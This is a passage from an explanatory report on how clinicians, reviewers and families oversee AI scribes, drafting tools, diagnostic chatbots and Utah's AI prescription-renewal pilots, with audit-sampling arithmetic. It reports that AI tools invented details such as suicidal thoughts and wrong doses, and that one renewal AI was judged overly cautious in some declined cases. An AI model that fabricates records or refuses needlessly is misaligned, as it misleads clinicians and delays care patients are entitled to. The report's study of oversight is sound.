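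Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the results in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers checked every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. One social worker found and deleted signs of suicidal thinking that the tool had invented. Other errors were missed. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen wrong names, and talk about somebody's cat, in a child's file.

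None of the interviewees thought their own records contained such errors, though some had seen them in colleagues' records. Perhaps the careful ones volunteered to be interviewed, but people may also overrate their own checking.

Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, requires staff to edit every note and take ownership of it. Its service director, Stephen Morgan, likens the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist. That comparison is too generous, because the tool can add things nobody said, such as suicidal thoughts. Line managers also check that records are personal to the family. This should catch bland or generic writing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting is unlikely to spot a plausible invention.

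People care a great deal about whether someone checks the AI-drafted records about them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* describes a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. In the webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York said that ratings dropped on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. The carers weren't told how long the check took.

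There is less evidence about care in people's homes. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea who work with older people in their homes. Over two weeks, the workers found that it picked up information they had missed during interviews, so a draft can also help workers catch their own omissions.

### What it costs to check every word

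In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how three physicians reviewed 24 reports that a model had drafted on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. The drafts were about as good as the physicians' own reports. The physicians changed only 8.3% of the content on average and found one minor problem. But they reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for every word and felt obliged to check them all. The paper calls this conflict the "accountability paradox".

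The pilot is very small, and the physicians rated the time saved on a questionnaire instead of being timed. More than half the cases were urgent, which probably encouraged thorough checking. Still, the conflict between saving time and checking thoroughly doesn't depend on the pilot's numbers, because a more accurate model leaves less to correct but a physician who checks everything has just as much to read.

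Suppose a physician signs 20 notes a day and needs six minutes to write one herself. A drafted note contains 25 statements, eight of them about high-risk matters such as drugs and allergies. She needs two minutes to read the draft attentively, plus ten seconds for each statement she compares with the transcript. The last two rows of the table assume that each sentence links to its source, which cuts the ten seconds to five.

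| Method | Time per note | Time per day | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the note herself | 6 min | 120 min | |
| Skim the draft | 1 min | 20 min | 100 min |
| Read it and check all 25 statements | 6 min 10 s | 123 min | None (3 min lost) |
| Read it and check the 8 high-risk statements | 3 min 20 s | 67 min | 53 min |
| Check all 25, with links | 4 min 5 s | 82 min | 38 min |
| Check the 8, with links | 2 min 40 s | 53 min | 67 min |

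Skimming saves the most time, and may well account for some of the savings that services report. At the Davis rate, the physician's 20 daily drafts would contain about one serious error. If she caught only a third of these errors, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, she would sign about two every three days. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that employers should protect some of the saved time for review instead of filling it with more work.

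### Where to look first

Source links make it quicker to check what the draft contains. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), traceable sources cut verification time by roughly 50% to 64%. The task was reasoning about rare diseases, though, so the saving for visit notes could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues placed charts beside the sentences they supported, and physicians rated information about as easy to find as in their usual practice.

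A link can also give false reassurance. If the scribe took Mrs Doyle's dose from her medication list, the link would lead to the list, and "twice a day" would look correct. Links also don't help the reader find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link.

Requiring physicians to check drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up can expose some omissions, because they have to look for each item even if the draft doesn't mention it. Of the 618 errors that Fox and colleagues found, the largest group, 111, concerned allergies and medicines. In one note the scribe halved a paracetamol dose. In another, for a patient with chest pain, it recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible. Follow-up needs checking too. One clinician told a patient to make urgent contact about sudden weight gain, and the scribe recorded this as part of a routine booking.

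Those four items would still miss several common errors. Fox and colleagues would also have the signer check that:

- the patient's name and sex are right, if they didn't come from the record
- the note includes the diagnosis the clinician gave the patient
- any examination in the note really took place (two scribes recorded physical examinations during telephone calls)
- tests and prescriptions listed as done weren't just planned

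A second model can check a drafted note for omissions, but so far not very well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods. The more sensitive one, which listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each in the note, caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. If a physician had 20 notes a day and 18% of them had an omission, this method would produce about one correct flag and one false alarm a day, and miss two or more faulty notes. These rates come from a specially built set of notes and may not hold in a clinic.

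Drafted replies need a different check, because two of the four errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were failures to recognise an emergency. A nurse could read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before opening the draft. For Anne's message about dizziness, she would also need to look in the chart for the recent dose increase. That would probably take longer than the 20 seconds a draft saves, so a clinic might do better to turn drafting off for messages about new symptoms and keep it for questions about appointments and forms.

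## Supervising a model that talks to patients first

A nurse who checks a model's draft reply to a patient can read the patient's message first. But when a model interviews the patient, it also chooses the questions, and the clinician sees only the answers to those. An accurate summary of the conversation can still leave out that a patient takes one water pill a day, because the model never asked how many she takes.

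A clinic can keep a human in the loop by having the model withhold its advice until a clinician has read the patient interview. Or it can put the human on the loop, letting the model act and having a clinician review some cases.

### Advice that waits for a physician

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the more cautious arrangement. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE system that interviews patients by text but must not give individual medical advice. They count as advice any diagnosis, or any recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle, tailored to the patient. A case goes through five steps:

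1. g-AMIE asks about symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to tell them apart.
2. A separate component reads each reply before the patient sees it and tries to rewrite any that contain advice.
3. g-AMIE summarises the conversation, and the patient can correct the summary.
4. g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
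5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, makes any changes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. The patient has to wait for the physician, which is fine for a mild rash. But if Mrs Doyle reported that she couldn't breathe lying down, someone would need to know at once, so a clinic would have to add a way for emergencies to bypass the queue.

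Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians followed a rule against giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others graded the results.

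| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed the right diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A model scored the diagnoses, and a single grader judged whether each interview contained advice. People don't always agree on what counts as advice. When three people labelled replies from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

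Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in this way of working. Physicians are also used to telling patients what they think. The study is better evidence that a model can collect enough information for a physician to work from. Graders found too little information for a decision in only 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases.

### What the reviewing physicians changed

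The reviewers sent nearly all of g-AMIE's messages, but they saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of its plans. They often added a missing test or moved the patient to a higher level of care. They also shortened the notes, for example by cutting g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis. g-AMIE invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians did, and the reviewers consistently corrected these errors.

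Even so, their edits didn't reliably improve the cases. Graders rated g-AMIE's list of diagnoses better after editing in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. In the error formula's terms, the reviewers seem to have spoiled more diagnoses than they corrected. Some of this may reflect different tastes, since a physician who cuts an explanation to save the next reader time could lose marks from a grader who wanted it. But graders rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

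Physicians reviewed a g-AMIE case in about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier study needed for a text consultation. The time saved might be smaller compared with spoken visits, if talking is faster than typing. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review.

In interviews afterwards, the reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case and to contact the patient directly. They could only send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and they might have decided differently if they could have phoned the patient. The 93.3% figure is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied with the information g-AMIE had gathered.

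### The same system with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. This version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, before any clinician had approved them. A physician watched every chat live by screen share and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked. She spoke with the patient afterwards, and the patient saw a different clinician up to five days later.

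The physicians watching the chats stopped none of them. They spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE when it said a past operation was still to come. Having no stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Graders found its treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw, about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans but less practical and less cost-effective.

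The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients still raised one of these during the chat, because the reason on their booking wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A service that screens only at booking will miss people like them, so it also has to screen during the conversation.

Watching conversations live takes at least as much physician time as it saves. Doctors can instead review replies soon after they are sent. Vedadi and colleagues describe a telehealth chatbot called Mo, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over, though the patient may already have read it. The number of patients the chatbot can serve still depends on how many doctors are on duty.

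### Virtual urgent care

In virtual urgent care, the clinician usually meets the patient by video or text after the model has done the first interview. At K Health, for example, a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician reads the transcript and treats the patient, and a physician reviews every prescription before the service issues it. Meeting the patient is a stronger check than approving a written plan, because the clinician can ask questions the chatbot left out.

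The company Doctronic, which runs a similar service, compared its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent care telehealth visits. It reports the results in its proposal for a Utah pilot, which is included in the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases.

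Clinicians and the AI can agree on treatment even when they disagree on diagnosis, since many minor infections need the same rest and fluids. But agreement doesn't show that patients got better, and if the clinicians had read the AI's conclusions first, some may have deferred to the AI. The company also has an interest in the result. The Boston study is more informative about safety because its researchers checked patients' records eight weeks later, but it was small and had no comparison group.

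### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic's pilot in Utah goes further, because the plan is for its AI to renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the pilot began in January 2026, after the state waived rules that would have prevented it. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term and common conditions, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills, blood thinners and furosemide, but excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

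If Anne used the service for her mother's furosemide, she would photograph the bottle, and the software would check Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. The AI would then ask about the dose, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. The bottle and the database would both show two tablets a day, so the AI could learn only from Anne that her mother takes one. Because of this discrepancy, the case should go to a physician.

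The agreement calls this a handover trigger, or in its own terms an "automatic escalation" trigger. A case goes to a physician if:

- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the answers conflict, fall outside guidelines or suggest a complication
- the patient asks for a human
- the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, has a concern

Human review is meant to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases.

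### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

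Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would recommend renewing 72, and the first physician would question six or seven of those. The AI would pass the other 28 to a physician, eight or nine of them needlessly. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians some work, but it could let through a few renewals that someone should have stopped.

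The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. If Anne had told the AI that the label was right, two physicians could approve the renewal and both be wrong about what Mrs Doyle takes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this gap and examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. The changes to the pilot listed in the State of Utah's later slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, include better record requirements, outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug.

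In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it will no longer apply once the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefits patients.

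Under a second Utah pilot with stricter conditions, the company Legion may renew some psychiatric medicines, but its AI must hand over at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be too low. But Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI about as often as with each other, according to the state's slides, so even a very good system might fail to meet these thresholds.

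Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that in October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. For a first prescription, the AI can't rely on an earlier clinician's choice of drug.

### How much a random sample can find

Once physicians stop reviewing every case, the service has to decide how many to check. If a share *p* of cases contain a serious error and a reviewer reads *n* random cases, the chance that she sees at least one error is:

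1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of cases contain errors, the chance that 100 cases are all free of errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the reviewer has about a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

| Cases with a serious error | 100 reviewed | 300 reviewed | 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

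These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians caught only about a third of the errors in drafted messages. At that rate, 300 reviews would have a 63% chance of revealing a problem that occurs 1% of the time, and a 95% chance would require about 900 reviews.

Even if physicians found no serious errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, it could still be about 0.24%, or one patient in 400. A software update can also change the error rate, so earlier results may no longer apply.

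Random samples work well for finding common errors. If a model doesn't ask about allergies in 5% of interviews, a reviewer who reads 100 will probably see about five examples. That is enough for her to notice the pattern and have someone fix it, even if she didn't know in advance what to look for.

Reviewing a random sample of calls is likely to miss rare, dangerous errors, or to find them too late. Suppose a model makes 10,000 check-up calls a month to patients like Mrs Doyle and mishandles an emergency in ten of them. A nurse who listens to a random 5% will hear 500 calls and have about a 40% chance of hearing at least one of the ten. By the time the nurse hears it, the patient may already be in hospital.

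Suppose the software instead passes a call to the nurse whenever the patient mentions chest pain, fainting or trouble breathing. If this catches nine of the ten emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls, she gets about 209 calls, which is less than half the work, and she can act in time to help. These numbers are invented, and a real service would have to measure how many emergencies its triggers miss.

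Triggers can only catch what somebody thought to include, so they could miss Mrs Doyle saying she feels "wobbly" when she is close to fainting. A nurse who also listens to a random sample of unflagged calls might notice this and add the word to the list. A service therefore needs triggers to protect individual patients and random samples to find what the triggers miss.

### What the supervising clinician must be able to do

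The supervising physician needs to see the full conversation. In one test case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen when it wrote its note, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could find this mistake with the transcript, but probably not from the note alone. She also needs time to read the conversation. In the Boston study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit.

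She must be able to contact the patient, because some errors don't show in the transcript. Asking Anne how many tablets she puts in the box each day would take a minute and settle the question of the dose.

If the model has already acted, the clinician must be able to reverse the action. For a renewal, this means cancelling it at the pharmacy and reaching the patient before she takes the tablets. Under Utah's final phase, however, a monthly review could find a mistaken 30-day renewal only after the patient has finished most of the supply.

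Finally, the supervising physician must be able to stop the service, or get someone to stop it quickly. Utah and Doctronic can each end their agreement at any time, but a physician who sees the same error three times in a morning needs a faster and narrower option, such as pausing renewals of one drug. The clinic must then have staff ready to take over those requests, because a patient with two days of heart medicine left still needs a renewal.

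## Families as observers, correctors and decision-makers in care

Health services can make better use of what relatives know by giving them a regular way to pass it on, rather than relying on a physician to think of phoning a daughter about her mother's tablets. Anyone who knows a patient well can notice changes. Relatives can also correct the record if they have access to it, and help make decisions, though deciding on the patient's behalf usually requires legal authority.

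### Asking parents whether a child is getting worse

In 2020, staff at Monash Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, began asking parents, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs after triage. If a parent said yes, staff asked further questions to confirm that the worry was about the child's condition, then followed the hospital's usual escalation procedure. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*

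HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) describes a study of 73,845 emergency presentations over 26 months. In 24,239 of them, staff recorded at least one answer from parents about whether they were worried. Among children whose parents were worried, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of those with no recorded concern. Only 4.7% of the 189,708 answers expressed concern, but staff asked most parents several times, and about one in five expressed concern at least once.

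A parent's worry is a good reason to look at the child again, although 93% of children with a worried parent never needed intensive care. A lack of worry is less reassuring than the 1.8% intensive care rate among the other children suggests. Applied to the children with recorded answers, the percentages imply that about 330 children with a worried parent and about 350 without one went to intensive care. Roughly half of the children who went to intensive care therefore had parents who never reported that their child was getting worse.

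The association has several possible explanations. Parents may notice signs that staff miss, such as a child who has stopped protesting, and may also worry about signs that staff have already seen. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on a children's medicine education site, reports that the odds of intensive care were 4.04 times as high when a parent was worried. After adjustment for vital signs, triage category, age and other differences, they were 1.72 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). Much of the unadjusted difference therefore reflects information the hospital already had, but a parent's worry still added some. After adjustment, worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. The analysis did not adjust for long-term illnesses, which could make both parental worry and intensive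 care more likely.

Staff also knew the parents' answers and were supposed to act on them. Some children may have gone to intensive care partly because a parent's worry led staff to examine them more closely. That might be good care, but it would strengthen the association between worry and intensive care admission without showing that the parent had predicted anything.

The timing is more direct evidence that parents sometimes notice a problem first. About 1,900 children had both a worried parent and abnormal vital signs with recorded times. The worry came first in 19.3% of these cases, according to The Independent, and the median lead was 7.3 hours. In the rest, the vital signs became abnormal first or at about the same time. None of this shows that asking the question saves lives. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals that do and don't ask it.

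### Martha's Rule

Monash's staff ask every parent, but other schemes depend on families to raise the alarm. England's Martha's Rule does both. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* and NHS England's core standards for hospitals set out how the rule should work:

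1. At least once a day, staff ask the patient how she feels and whether she is getting better or worse. They record the answer and act on it. A relative can help a patient who has dementia or is very young.
2. A relative who thinks the patient is getting worse tells the care team.
3. If the relative still feels that nobody is responding, she rings a dedicated hospital number. Patients and staff can ring it too.
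4. A clinician who isn't responsible for the patient's ongoing care reviews her quickly, or finds someone with the right skills to do so.
5. The reviewer explains the outcome to the person who called.

This is an urgent check on a patient who may be deteriorating, and it doesn't replace the existing right to seek a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment plan.

Hospitals received 16,160 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and May 2026, the period covered by the latest official breakdown, and 72% came through the family route. Of all the calls, 4,986 concerned acute deterioration. Treatment changed after 2,965 of those, including 664 in which the patient moved to intensive care or another higher level of care, or went to a specialist. By July the total number of calls had passed 19,000, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

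NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down a slightly earlier set of calls by who made them:

| Caller | Calls | Concerned deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

A call from staff was about twice as likely as a call from a family to concern a deteriorating patient, but families made so many more calls that they accounted for nearly two-thirds of these cases. Most of the families' other calls were also worthwhile, and many concerned delayed medicines or tests, or poor communication. The workload seems manageable, since there were 1,180 calls in March 2026 in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month.

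Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. In the year to May 2026, 82% of the deterioration calls concerned patients whose score would not have triggered escalation. Of those patients, 14% moved to a higher level of care or a specialist, and 55% had some other change in treatment. The 82% figure is high partly because families use the rule when they think nobody is responding, and staff are more likely to have responded already if the score was high. It doesn't mean that early warning scores miss 82% of deteriorating patients.

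NHS England says early evidence suggests that the rule is saving lives. Reviewers often changed treatment after a call, but the figures don't show what would have happened without it. Some patients would have received the same antibiotic an hour later on the next ward round. "Change in treatment" also includes ordering a scan or starting end-of-life care, so it doesn't always mean that a life was saved. A three-year national study began in July 2026, but it is mainly about how hospitals put the rule into practice.

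### Adding families' concerns to AI monitoring

The Monash study and the Martha's Rule data both show that relatives can know something useful that the measurements don't yet reflect, but neither tested AI. No published study seems to have tested whether adding a family's concern to AI-supported monitoring helps patients. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) come close in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, but they added nurses' concern rather than families'.

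A more typical system uses only what is already in the chart. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* describes software for children's intensive care that calculates risk from 550 features drawn from demographics, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. Given one child who would have a crisis within two hours and one who would not, it would rank the first as higher risk about 95% of the time. Adding the parents' answers might improve its predictions, or might make little difference in a unit that monitors children so closely.

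Suppose Mrs Doyle is in hospital and monitoring software rates her as low risk. Her daughter Anne tells the nurse that Mrs Doyle, who normally follows every conversation, has lost track of this one twice. If nobody has entered this observation, the software calculated the score without it, so the low score doesn't address Anne's concern. A nurse who used the score to reassure Anne would be showing automation bias. Even if the software included the observation, it might give it too little weight to trigger an alert. Until someone tests this, the safer design is the one Martha's Rule already uses, in which a relative's call brings a clinician to the bedside whatever the score is.

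### Correcting the record

Patients find many errors when they read their notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*. Of nearly 22,900 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% reported a mistake. About 42% of those, or roughly one reader in 11, considered it serious. Common complaints were about diagnoses, medical history and medicines.

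The patients judged these to be mistakes, and nobody checked most of them against what had happened at the visit. Only about a fifth of invited patients took part, and those who had found an error may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates the spread of ambient scribes. Studies of scribes have mostly used physicians or other models to find errors, so it is unclear how many mistakes in AI-drafted notes patients and relatives would catch.

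Patients and families are well placed to catch some of the errors in a note. Anne would spot the wrong furosemide dose, and any patient would know that nobody examined her abdomen during a telephone call. But neither is likely to notice that the plan is missing a blood test or that a potassium result has the wrong units. Patients and physicians should therefore catch partly different errors, so having both read a note should remove more errors than having two physicians read it.

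Most patients who read their notes do so after the physician has signed them. To catch errors sooner, the physician could read the medicine list aloud before Mrs Doyle leaves. Asking "Furosemide, one tablet twice a day?" takes a few seconds, and Anne would correct the mistake at once. In the trial of Google's g-AMIE, the patient actors could correct the model's summary before it reached a physician. A clinic that sends patients a questionnaire or has a model interview them first could also let them check the summary.

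Relatives make mistakes too. Anne might be thinking of a different white tablet, and changing a correct dose on her word would add an error. The physician should check the bottle or the refill record, then write down who said what: "Prescribed twice daily; daughter reports giving one tablet each morning." This is better than replacing "twice" with "once" because the next reader can see both the prescription and the daughter's account. A model that summarises the chart can also detect the difference.

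In the United States, patients have a legal right to ask for an amendment to their record, though the provider can refuse if it believes the record is accurate. If the clinic agrees, the correction still has to reach everyone who already received the wrong version. The cardiologist may still have a letter with the old dose, so someone at the clinic has to send her a corrected letter. Anne can help by asking who else received the note.

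### Deciding with the patient

If Mrs Doyle can make a decision, it is hers. To consent, she needs to know what the treatment is for, its main risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and to be free from pressure. Anne can help her mother remember questions or explain what bothers her at night, but filling the pill box doesn't give Anne the right to consent for her.

Clinicians generally judge capacity, the ability to make a particular decision, by whether a patient can understand the information, remember it long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Mrs Doyle might be too confused to decide about heart surgery but still able to say she doesn't want a tablet at bedtime. Disagreeing with her physician, or with a model's recommendation, doesn't mean she lacks capacity.

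If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, the law determines who decides for them. Many American states have a default order of relatives who can act as surrogate. In England, relatives have no such power unless the patient has formally granted it or a court has appointed them, so clinicians usually decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family. The surrogate's duty also varies by place. In the United States, a surrogate usually has to follow the patient's known wishes. If there are none, she should choose what the patient would have chosen, not what she would want for herself, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment. If she can't tell what the patient would have chosen, she should decide in the patient's best interests.

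Surrogates find it hard to predict patients' wishes. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

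### Predicting what a patient would want

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014 that would use surveys of what people want in various situations to estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggest instead training a language model on the patient's own words, such as emails, messages and records of past treatment choices. They argue that such a tool is feasible and desirable, but they had not built one for clinical use.

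The case for trying a predictor is that surrogates misjudge patients' wishes about a third of the time and often find the responsibility distressing. But a predictor could be more accurate than surrogates without using any information about the patient. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a breathing machine in a certain situation. A program that predicts refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the pooled studies, but wrong about all 30 patients who would want the machine. A fair test would therefore have to include a predictor's accuracy for people whose wishes are unusual.

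A model trained on Mrs Doyle's own words might avoid this, if she had written anything relevant. If her emails are mostly about her garden and her grandchildren, a language model would have little evidence of her views on breathing machines, but it would probably still give a fluent answer. Her views may also have changed since she wrote the emails. Researchers can check a model's predictions by asking people who still have capacity what they would want, but someone who has lost capacity usually can't say whether the prediction was right.

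Even an accurate prediction would not be Mrs Doyle's decision. Some people would rather have a daughter decide, knowing she might get it wrong, than leave it to software, while others would rather spare her the choice. A clinic could ask patients which they prefer while they can still answer, and record their treatment wishes in the same conversation so that there is less to predict. If a clinic uses a predictor, Anne should give her own view before she sees the predicted percentage, which could easily change what she remembers.

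### When relatives are absent, unheard or in conflict

Some patients have nobody to speak for them. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from an NIHR policy research unit that studies the quality and safety of care, outlines the early evaluation of Martha's Rule, which looked closely at three hospital trusts and surveyed the public. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that the evaluation found barriers for isolated people, older adults, and people with cognitive impairments or language difficulties. Only 32% of the public had heard of the rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. A service that relies on families to catch its AI's mistakes would protect these patients least. The core standards let a member of staff speak up for a patient with dementia who has no support, though the staff member may barely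 know the patient.

Other relatives are present, but the record contains no concerns from them. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* followed 12 seriously deteriorating patients at two sites in 2019 and found a relative's concern in the notes of only one. Perhaps few relatives raised concerns, but software that reads the chart would have missed any that staff heard and didn't write down.

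Relatives can also notice problems too late. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study at a hospital in Malawi, warns that caregivers with little medical knowledge may be slow to report convulsions or trouble breathing. It recommends that families and staff share the monitoring. Where nurses are scarce, hospital staff may be tempted to leave more of the monitoring to families, particularly if software also seems to be monitoring the patient.

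A relative and a patient may want different things. Anne might press for the higher dose because she is frightened of another hospital stay, while her mother, Mrs Doyle, would accept that risk to get a night's sleep. The physician should ask Mrs Doyle privately what she wants before entering the family's preference into a decision-support tool as if it were hers.

Privacy can also limit what a relative should see. If Mrs Doyle tells the physician that she fell last week and doesn't want Anne to know, an ambient scribe may put the fall in the visit note. Anne could read it there if she has access to her mother's online record. The physician needs the fall in the chart because it may mean that the dose is too high. She should ask Mrs Doyle what Anne may see, and check the sharing settings before signing the note.

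## Family caregivers and care workers who use models themselves

When Anne asks a chatbot about her mother's tablets, it has only the facts she gives it, and no clinician sees the answer before she acts on it. A nurse who doubts a model's draft can open the chart or ask a pharmacist, but Anne has only the label, the leaflet and what she remembers from the last appointment. If her mother were in an English hospital, Anne could ring the Martha's Rule number, but at home the closest equivalent is the emergency services.

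### One missed tablet

Suppose Anne visits her mother at three on a Saturday afternoon and finds the water pill due at eight that morning still in the box. Her mother is muddled and thinks it is Tuesday. Anne asks a model, "Mum is 82 and missed her water pill this morning. Can she take it now?"

The chatbot may well give sound advice about the pill. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Advising on missed or delayed doses of medicines*, which is guidance for health professionals, starts with the leaflet that comes with the medicine. If neither the leaflet nor the NHS website covers missed doses, these rules suit most medicines:

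- If the dose is up to two hours late, take it.
- If it is later than that and the medicine is taken once or twice a day, take it on remembering, unless the next dose is due within a few hours.
- If it is later than that and the medicine is taken more than twice a day, skip it and take the next dose as usual.
- Never double a dose to catch up, unless a prescriber advises it.

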